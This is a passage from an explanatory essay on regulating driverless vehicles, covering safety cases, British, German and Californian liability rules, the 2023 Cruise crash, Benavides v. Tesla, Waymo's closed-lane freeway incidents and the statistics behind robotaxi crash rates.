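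Critics of safety cases, including the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. The crash of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports this concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway.

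One reply is that the Nimrod's safety case was a bad one, written decades after the aircraft entered service. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* proposes developing the argument along with the vehicle, so that designers can still change the design when they find a gap. A company can also pay independent reviewers to challenge the argument, for example by searching for scenes that mislead both the assistant and the ADS, but this helps only if the reviewers can delay a launch.

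Outsiders also object that the company chooses the evidence and keeps much of it secret. None of the companies that wrote to Markey disclosed how often its assistants give wrong answers. Companies can reply that regulators may read confidential material without publishing it. That is reasonable if the regulator has staff who can follow the argument and ask for missing evidence.

No safety case can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Defenders of safety cases answer that a company should keep testing its case against what happens on the road. In the van example, the company could state in advance how high the error rate must be before it stops letting its taxis pass the van on a person's advice. Without such a limit, the company could easily treat each bad approval as one person's mistake and leave the safety case unchanged.

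## Who is responsible when no one is driving?

If a remote assistant's bad advice puts a cyclist in hospital, a better safety case will help prevent similar injuries, but somebody still has to pay for this one, and the police will want to know whom to charge. For a century, both inquiries have usually started with the driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but there was no driver to ticket.

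### What a driver answers for

A human driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist may face several legal proceedings. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which they must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The cyclist can claim compensation, which the driver's insurer normally pays. A licensing authority can also take away the driver's licence to protect other people. These proceedings are separate, but they all concern the same person, so the differences seldom matter outside court.

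A company can pay compensation but cannot go to prison, and software has no state of mind for a prosecutor to prove. When no one is driving, lawmakers therefore have to decide separately who pays for any harm, whom a court may punish and who must prevent it from happening again.

Britain dealt with compensation first. Under a 2018 law, when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer or a software supplier. This spares victims a long dispute over whose code failed. The law is in force, but it applies only to vehicles on an official list, which the government had not published by February 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026).

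### Britain's new legal roles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with punishment and prevention. It applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road to intervene. A car with a level 2 feature does not qualify, even if it steers well, and the person behind the wheel remains its driver.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must be of good repute and have the money and competence to do the job.

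To decide whether a vehicle has broken a traffic rule, the authorities imagine a person in control of it. If that person would have committed an offence or owed a penalty charge, the vehicle has committed a "traffic infraction". They must also assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so it doesn't matter whether software can be careless. The government can then order the self-driving entity to correct the problem, compensate the people affected or pay a penalty.

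A vehicle that travels with nobody ready to drive also needs a licensed company, which the Act calls a no-user-in-charge operator, to oversee the journey. This company must detect and respond to problems. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) gives maintenance, passengers in difficulty and emergencies as examples. One business may hold both roles. It will be a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed company overseeing it, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody.

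### The user-in-charge

Some authorised vehicles will need a person in the driver's seat, as level 3 cars do. While the ADS is engaged, that person is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be convicted for the way the vehicle drives. If the car follows a lorry too closely on the motorway, for example, the user commits no offence. The user must still be awake, sober and licensed, pay any tolls, and remain liable if they choose to leave the car illegally parked. They may use the car's built-in screen but not a mobile phone.

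The immunity also has a time limit. When the vehicle issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, the user has a set period to take control. After that, according to the Department for Transport, the user is responsible for how the vehicle drives, even if they never touch the wheel. The Act does not specify the length of the period, but a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, which has become an informal international benchmark.

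Responsibility therefore passes to the user at a definite moment, but situation awareness returns gradually, and faster in some people than in others. The Act softens this by requiring that the period be long enough for the user to prepare and that the vehicle drive safely and legally until it ends. The vehicle must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. If it fails to and an offence results, a user who slept through the alert keeps the immunity for that offence.

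A user who takes over just as something goes wrong also has some protection. Suppose the car changes lanes into a gap that is too small and hands over a second before it hits the van behind. The user commits no offence if the collision results from what the car did and a careful and competent driver could not have done better in the circumstances. But the user has to prove that they were in charge at the time, and usually also that the takeover period hadn't run out. That will be hard without the vehicle's records, which the manufacturer may hold.

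### Mostly not in force

Hardly any of this applies yet. The table shows the position in Great Britain in late 2026, based on the Act's commencement notes and on Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

| Part of the law | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays the victim first (2018 law) | In force |
| Offences of tampering with a vehicle's software or fitting unsuitable software | In force since January 2026 |
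| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since May 2026, apart from the civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules |
| Ban on advertising unauthorised vehicles as "self-driving" or "driverless" | From 7 January 2027 |
| Self-driving entities, user-in-charge immunity and licensed operators | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and its consultation on a draft closed only in September 2026. For now, Britain has no users-in-charge, so nobody can claim the immunity.

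Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying London's first robotaxi passengers on 3 September 2026 under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the car throughout the trip, even while the software drives.

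### Germany's supervisor and California's notices

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created a new role for a person, the technical supervisor, rather than relying only on companies. The supervisor must be a human being, who approves or suggests manoeuvres and can switch the vehicle off remotely. The supervisor isn't the driver and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must respond when it sends a request. They may approve a manoeuvre only if it would not endanger traffic. The vehicle's registered keeper must insure both the supervisor and the vehicle.

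Under Germany's separate ordinance on remote driving, a person who steers a vehicle remotely is its driver and has a driver's duties. That person can get an ordinary traffic ticket, but a worker who only approves the vehicle's path cannot, even if both sit in the same room and look at the same images.

Since 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance against the manufacturer. According to the California State Assembly, the officer leaves the notice in the vehicle with the registration papers, and the company must pass it on to the state's DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. Officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it isn't clear how they could check that the notice arrived.

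The notice also carries no set penalty, but a fixed fine might not change much. Suppose a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week runs a red light once every million miles and pays $500 each time. The company would owe $2,000 a week, much less than the cost of having engineers look for the fault. Notices are more useful as evidence, because the DMV can ask for the video and sensor data behind them and could restrict the company's permit if it finds a pattern.

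California's rules for remote workers set out who may do the job. Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, and the DMV accepts foreign licences. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have a clean record. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of cars have no such limit, although taxi drivers do.

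### One red light under three sets of rules

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches temporary traffic lights at roadworks. A parked lorry partly hides the signal, and the ADS requests help from a remote assistant, who wrongly says that the red light doesn't apply to the taxi's lane. The taxi drives through and knocks down a cyclist.

| Question | Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Germany | California |
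|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the red light? | The self-driving entity, with one exception | Nobody as driver; the authorities can examine whether the supervisor, keeper or manufacturer neglected a duty | The manufacturer, which receives a notice with no set penalty |
| What happens to the remote worker? | No driving offence, because they were not in control | Possible liability for approving the manoeuvre carelessly | No ticket; the DMV can check their training and licence |
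| Who pays the cyclist? | The vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The company or its insurer, if the cyclist can show negligence or a defect |

Under the British exception, the self-driving entity avoids a penalty if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the licensed operating company's failure to meet a requirement of its licence. An assistant's honest mistake would probably not be enough, because a well-trained person can misread a picture without the employer breaking any rule. The ADS also drove through a light it had detected as red. The Department for Transport holds that remote assistance should not be safety critical and that the ADS should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If that becomes a rule, a manufacturer will find it hard to put all the blame on the assistant's advice.

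The exception could still cause trouble when one company builds the vehicle and another runs the service. The manufacturer would have a reason to blame the operating company for a careless answer, and the operating company would have a reason to blame the manufacturer for a badly worded question. A company that does both has no one else to pass the penalty to.

If a Wayve car ran a red light in London today, the person in the driver's seat would be responsible. That person could have seen the signal and braked, but would not have designed the software that misjudged it.

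### The Cruise crash

The best-known American crash of a driverless car happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the next lane and fled. A driverless car from General Motors' Cruise was in that lane, and it braked hard but ran her over and stopped.

The ADS, acting alone, then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The car drove towards the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

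Exponent distinguished the initial impact from the drag that followed. A human driver might well have hit the woman too, since she landed in front of the Cruise car with almost no warning. But the ADS then moved the car to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her and making her injuries worse.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the drag, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired. That day, staff met city officials, the DMV and NHTSA. They intended to show the whole video and let officials see the drag for themselves, but a poor internet connection may have kept some from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the drag. Journalists saw a version that ended at the first impact. Cruise's public statement said the car had braked but left out that it had then moved again.

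The DMV said that Cruise's staff, at their meeting, showed it only the footage from before the car dragged the woman, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown all the footage. Even by Cruise's account, its staff did not bring up the dragging, which had probably made the woman's severe injuries worse.

Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation. The California State Assembly notes that regulators had already gotten Cruise to halve its fleet that August, after its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. Vogt resigned as chief executive in November, and the company dismissed nine other leaders in December.

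Cruise later agreed to pay California's transport regulator $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete disclosure. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000 under an agreement that let it avoid trial. These sums were small compared with the roughly $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company, and losing the permit and the trust needed to regain it did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only cause. General Motors still uses the technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise.

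The software fault was easier to fix, and within weeks Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Even if its staff had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended the permit, because dragging a person is a good reason to suspend one. But regulators depend on companies to tell them what happened inside a vehicle, and when a company leaves out the worst part, regulators have reason to doubt everything else it has told them.

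Under Britain's Act, this kind of silence is itself a crime. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it must provide. So does the individual it has named as responsible for that information, unless they took all reasonable precautions, and any senior manager who went along with it. The maximum sentence is five years, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise's conduct might have fallen under the lesser offence, but the more serious one would have required another crash of the same kind.

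### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an accident in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She compares this to the way a worker absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

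One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a startled crew. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and paid too little attention to the automation that had made those errors more likely.

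But the nearest person is sometimes at fault, so Elish's argument needs a test of how much control that person had. A reasonable test is whether an attentive person with the same information and time could have prevented the harm. Nobody at Cruise could have prevented the dragging by paying attention that evening. The safety driver in Tempe could have prevented the death there, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Elish's argument still fits the decision to prosecute her and not Uber.

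With remote assistants, by contrast, the evidence so far suggests that blame falls on the company. After an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, officials and the press blamed Waymo, and few people outside the company know who the assistant was. At Cruise, the blame reached the chief executive. It is easier to blame a driver whose face appears in the video than one member of a team in another state.

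This may not last. Nobody was hurt in Austin, but after a death, the victim's family and the company might want a more definite culprit. The assistant's click would be in the log with a name and a time, while the decision to let the ADS rely on a single answer might be spread over two years of design meetings. The assistant in Austin controlled the answer, so it is fair to assign them some of the responsibility. The employer controlled how clear the picture was, how busy the assistant was and what the car did with the answer.

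Germany's approach is more exposed to this problem than Britain's because it gives a named person a legal duty to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe. But that duty also gives the supervisor a strong reason to refuse a doubtful manoeuvre, and they can tell an impatient manager that the law requires them to refuse. Britain will have accident inspectors who look for causes and are not allowed to assign blame, which should make it easier for workers to admit what they missed.

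The drivers in London's Wayve cars are closest to what Elish describes. They are liable for every mile, though the software does much of the driving. Whether that is fair depends on how well they can see a mistake coming. They can reasonably be held responsible for a car that drifts slowly towards a red light. If the car swerves and leaves the driver half a second to react, legal responsibility will still fall first on the driver.

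### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way a criminal court usually can't. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

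Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator, overriding the car's automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million in compensation to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter.

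McGee was clearly at fault by the test of control, and the jury put most of the responsibility on him. But if he alone had been held responsible, Tesla would have had no reason to change anything. The verdict treats drivers' predictable inattention as something designers must plan for, which is close to what the NTSB has asked of carmakers.

The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than" supported it, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked the appeals court to throw it out. They object to the size of the punitive award and to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). They worry that a carmaker could meet every federal rule and still lose in court for leaving out something no rule required. But federal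 rules don't require driver monitoring in level 2 cars, so complying with them shows little about whether a carmaker guarded against drivers looking away.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, this cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, but would not change the finding that Tesla was 33% responsible.

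## How do authorities decide when the driver can be removed?

Unlike a jury, which reaches its verdict years after a crash, a regulator issuing a permit has to decide beforehand, when the company may have few driverless miles to show. Approving too early puts people on the road at risk, while waiting too long delays a vehicle that may be safer than human drivers. California adopted a new procedure for these decisions in April 2026. It faced a hard test within seven months, when Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

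### California's three stages

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the rules became final on 28 April. A company must test first with a safety driver in the seat and then without one before it may apply to offer a commercial service. Each step needs its own permit. The minimum distances in the table come from California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

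| Step | Cars and light vans | Vehicles over 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Before commercial service | 50,000 more miles without one | 500,000 more miles without one |
| Before a major change, such as a new type of road | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

California previously barred the heavier vehicles. Their makers may now complete up to 400,000 of each 500,000 test miles in other states, if they send California the same reports about that testing. A robotaxi company also needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers.

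The applicant must also submit a safety case, which outside experts may help the DMV review. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the company must describe how its evidence supports the argument but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence. This keeps the document readable, but the department must rely on the company's summary unless it asks for more.

Before granting a permit for commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the ADS does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the rules don't define this phrase. Some discretion is sensible, because there is no agreed numerical threshold for safety. But without a definition, companies can't tell how safe their systems must be, and the public can't check whether the DMV applied the same standard to every company.

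The rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the Teamsters union in California has vowed to sue and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day take 50 days to cover 50,000 miles, while Waymo's fleet, at its February rate of 4 million miles a week, takes about two hours.

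The distance is enough to expose a system that makes a dangerous mistake every few thousand miles, but it reveals very little about serious crashes. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, and a new ADS is ten times worse, with one every 500,000. The ADS would have about a 90% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash. A heavy truck with the same crash rate would have a 37% chance of completing 500,000 miles without one.

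Deaths are even rarer. If a fleet has r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn). *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses this kind of calculation. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. No regulator can require that many miles before issuing the first permit. The mileage minimum therefore serves as an entry requirement, and regulators base their decision on the safety case, simulations, track tests and what happens after the launch.

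### New reports from the road

The DMV rewrote its reporting rules to monitor vehicles after they receive a permit. It dropped disengagement reports because they had not given "meaningful safety insights". Under those reports, a company looked worse if its safety drivers were cautious and took over early than if they were careless. Companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degraded performance kept the ADS from driving reliably.

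Holders of a driverless testing permit must also report every month on immobilised vehicles, meaning those that someone has to retrieve or drive out of a traffic lane. Among other things, they must state whether the vehicle was on rail tracks, whether another of their vehicles had also got stuck within 50 metres, and what they tried before a person moved the vehicle, including remote assistance.

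That last item is a rare official record of remote help, but it will mainly cover cases in which the help failed. If a remote assistant's advice gets the vehicle going again, the stop doesn't count as an immobilisation and the company doesn't have to report it to the DMV.

### Restricting part of a permit

Under the new rules, the DMV can also limit a permit without suspending it. It can cut the number of vehicles, bar them from certain areas or types of road, restrict the hours or weather in which they drive, or require a test driver or other staff on board. To have the limit lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem.

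Normally, the DMV must give 30 days' notice before it restricts a commercial permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue unchanged until investigators finish their work. The department can therefore take vehicles off a road before it knows why they fail. The company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime.

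### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Paoletto reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. By the following autumn, it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

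On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a work zone with the police behind it. Waymo paused its freeway trips and in June recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that had passed signs announcing a closed ramp.

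The cars then went back on the freeways. The table traces the second round of failures, based on the recall documents as Rivers and Wilkins report them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in which cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones marked as closed |
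| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| 17 November | News of the ban becomes public; Waymo pauses freeway trips in all its markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles |

None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. Sources disagree about the date of the last three. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered the closure on Route 101 on 5 November, before the software update. The recall documents date three entries to 9 November, after the update, which better fits the account in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The date matters because only entries after the update would show that it had failed.

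The DMV said it imposed the ban because of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Its spokesperson told KQED that the incursions had continued despite restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents. The car that tried to pass a police traffic break on Highway 280 also contributed to the decision.

At the end of November, Waymo still had no software remedy for the second recall. For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

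### What the permit process missed

Waymo had far more test miles than any California rule requires, so a higher minimum would not have kept it off the freeways. Entering a closed lane is too rare a failure for general mileage to expose. At February's pace, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If a tenth of that was on freeways, which is a guess, the cars entered a closed lane about once every 210,000 freeway miles. At that rate, a company that tested for the 25,000 miles now required for a new type of road would have had roughly an 11% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

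Counting freeway closures would work better than counting miles because it measures the relevant hazard directly. If a car with a safety driver passed 300 different closures, by night and in rain as well as on clear days, and entered none of them, testers could be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than about one in 100. That rate may still be too high for a fleet of thousands.

Applicants must also tell the DMV under which conditions their vehicles can't operate reliably, and the rules give construction zones as an example. This helps only with weaknesses the company already knows about. Excluding work zones from the operational design domain would not have solved the problem either, because a car has to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it.

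The new monthly reports have a similar gap. A car that drives smoothly past the cones at 60 mph would not appear in the figures on immobilisations, collisions or hard braking. A police officer who saw it could issue a notice of noncompliance, but work crews can't. During testing, a safety driver might steer away from the cones in good time, and the company would then have to decide whether the ADS had malfunctioned or merely made a poor choice. The old disengagement reports were noisy, but they would have been more likely to include that takeover.

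The weakest point was probably the return to the freeways after the first recall. A company that wants to use a new type of road must drive at least 25,000 test miles there. To have a restriction lifted, a company must convince the DMV that it has fixed the fault, but the rules set no minimum for testing. The DMV can demand as much evidence as it likes. Paoletto reports that this time Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

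### What the partial restriction made possible

In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never carried passengers without a driver again. A regulator may hesitate to use its main tool when it is that drastic. Waymo's 11 incidents had hurt nobody, and closing its whole California service over them would have stranded many riders and removed cars from city streets where this fault doesn't arise.

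The DMV imposed the freeway restriction within two days of the last incidents listed in the recall. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained employee in the car, so the state has in effect required a driver again on one type of road.

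The DMV could have gone further. Its rules allow it to immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system, and the November recall covers Waymo's entire fleet. Leaving the street service alone was reasonable if the fault is confined to freeways, but it may also affect driving on city streets. A car that misreads a row of cones or a line of police vehicles has trouble understanding temporary instructions, which are common on city streets too. Waymo filed a recall over police hand signals on the same day.

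A state's restriction also applies only within that state. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that California's order did not cover Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo stopped freeway trips voluntarily.

### Approval in other places

Governments disagree about whether to approve the vehicle, the company or the service, and about when.

In **Great Britain**, the Automated Vehicles Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads will be safer than they would be without these vehicles. Matching careful and competent drivers is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because police record crashes for drivers in general and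 nobody keeps a separate crash rate for the careful and competent ones. The principles are still a draft, and Britain cannot authorise any vehicle without them.

**The United Nations** has a forum in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Its existing regulation on automated lane keeping covers one level 3 function on motorways. In January 2026, a working party approved a much broader draft for automated driving systems and sent it to the full forum for a vote planned for June. The draft combines an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after launch. European countries and Japan approve vehicle types before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the working party prepared a version for each system. Neither version covers whether a particular city should accept robotaxis.

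**The US federal government** doesn't license driverless services. NHTSA sets equipment standards, manufacturers certify that they meet them, and the agency can order a recall when it finds a defect. A car with ordinary controls can therefore operate without a driver and without federal approval. Many of the standards assume a steering wheel and pedals, however, so a vehicle without them may need an exemption. That need depends on the vehicle's equipment, not on how well it drives. In August 2025, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi for demonstrations on public roads. Commercial use required a different exemption, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer.

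**China** combines national pilots with local permits. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved its first two level 3 car models, each for certain roads and at limited speeds. Cities license robotaxis, and Beijing moved the safety employee in stages from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back row and finally out of the car. The transport ministry's 2023 trial guidelines call for at least one remote safety worker for every three fully driverless taxis. California sets no ratio but requires companies to explain how they decide how many remote assistants they need. The Chinese ratio is easy to check but doesn't reflect how often the cars need help, and Pony.ai's target of 30 vehicles per assistant was ten times the guidelines' maximum of three. Incidents can also affect approvals, and new licences were halted after the Wuhan stoppage.

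### Taking the last employee out

Where no authority sets the stages for removing the driver, the company decides when to stop putting an employee in the vehicle. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel. Texas did not yet require a state permit. In January 2026, Tesla began to offer some rides without an employee on board, but most of its cars there still carried monitors. Electrek reported that a second Tesla followed some of the cars without monitors, and argued that the company had only moved the monitor to another vehicle.

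Mixing monitored and unmonitored cars is a sensible way to start, as long as the company compares them honestly. If a monitor intervenes once every 20,000 miles, the company should estimate what would have happened without the intervention and scale the result to the miles it plans to drive. Tesla has not published such a figure. A monitor in the passenger seat is also a weak safeguard, because someone who can only stop the car can't steer it out of another vehicle's way.

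Aurora's trucks show that pressure to keep a person on board can come from a supplier. The company began driverless freight trips between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked it to put somebody in the driver's seat, citing prototype parts in the truck. Aurora agreed but maintained that the observer was unnecessary for safety and would not drive. This puts the observer in an awkward position if they see a hazard ahead.

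A federal rule about roadside warnings also nearly kept people in the trucks. When a truck stops on the road or shoulder, its driver must set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, and a driverless truck has nobody to do this. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal truck safety agency refused in December 2024, finding that the companies had not shown the beacons to be as safe, and Aurora sued. The agency granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

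The agency had a fair point, because triangles placed 100 feet behind a truck may warn drivers earlier than a light on its cab, particularly beyond a bend. But walking along a freeway shoulder with triangles is dangerous too. An experiment can test which method leads to fewer crashes by measuring when approaching drivers slow down or change lanes. Without a waiver, Aurora would have needed a person in every truck, or close behind it, to put out triangles, a job unrelated to driving.

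### Waymo's crash record

Regulators now have a large body of evidence about driverless cars in service, most of it from Waymo. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It has since raised the figure to 95%.

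Such a comparison requires a crash rate for human drivers under similar conditions. Kusano and colleagues started from police records in the counties where Waymo operates and left out freeway crashes, because none of the driverless miles in the study were on freeways. They also adjusted for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive a third of their miles downtown. Their citywide average is two. If robotaxis drive 80% of their miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.4, and using the citywide average instead would make them look worse than they are.

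Crash reporting also differs between robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report minor crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves, and NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Researchers can only estimate how much to correct for this underreporting. Crashes with serious injuries need less correction because they usually bring an ambulance and a police report. Crashes that set off an airbag are also hard to hide.

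The benchmark counts crashes regardless of who caused them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Human drivers' figures include crashes they didn't cause, so leaving such crashes out of Waymo's figures would bias the comparison.

If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, they would have about 25 over 127 million miles. Suppose driverless cars have three over the same distance, or nearly 90% fewer. Given the role of chance, three crashes would be consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 65% to 98%, so the result is strong evidence of an improvement but not of its exact size. The difference between a 90% and a 95% reduction could be only one or two crashes. Deaths are too few to compare reliably, since human drivers would have only one or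 two over the same distance.

Insurance claims offer a partial check on the crash figures. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re's records for human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage where human drivers would have had 78, and two for injuries where they would have had 26. Compared with newer cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Liability claims depend on fault, which the crash figures ignore, but both methods found lower rates for Waymo. Some of the researchers work for Waymo, so this isn't a fully independent test.

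Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, had no such tie. They matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles and found that automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and while turning. However, they had no mileage data from which to calculate crash rates, and their crash data mixed driverless systems with driver assistance. Their results are therefore more useful for finding weak spots than for judging a company's overall safety.

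Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the reports it files with NHTSA. The number of miles comes mainly from the company, though California's new mileage reports should make it easier to verify. This evidence applies only to Waymo, so its low injury rate is not a reason for a regulator to approve Tesla or Zoox.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's crash statistics exclude the 11 freeway incidents, the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, and every school bus that a car passed illegally without hitting a child. A near miss in a work zone can be a sign of future deaths, and a blocked ambulance may already have caused harm that does not appear in any crash report. Cities need separate rates for these events, such as minutes of blocked traffic per 100,000 miles, and a comparison with what human drivers cause.

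A good crash rate also reflects both the cars and the people who help them. If a remote assistant prevents a crash by telling a car that a road is closed, the whole service's crash rate improves. But if a company doubles its fleet without hiring more assistants, its old crash rate may not hold. Regulators would notice this sooner if they also tracked how many requests for help cars make per mile, how long they wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong.

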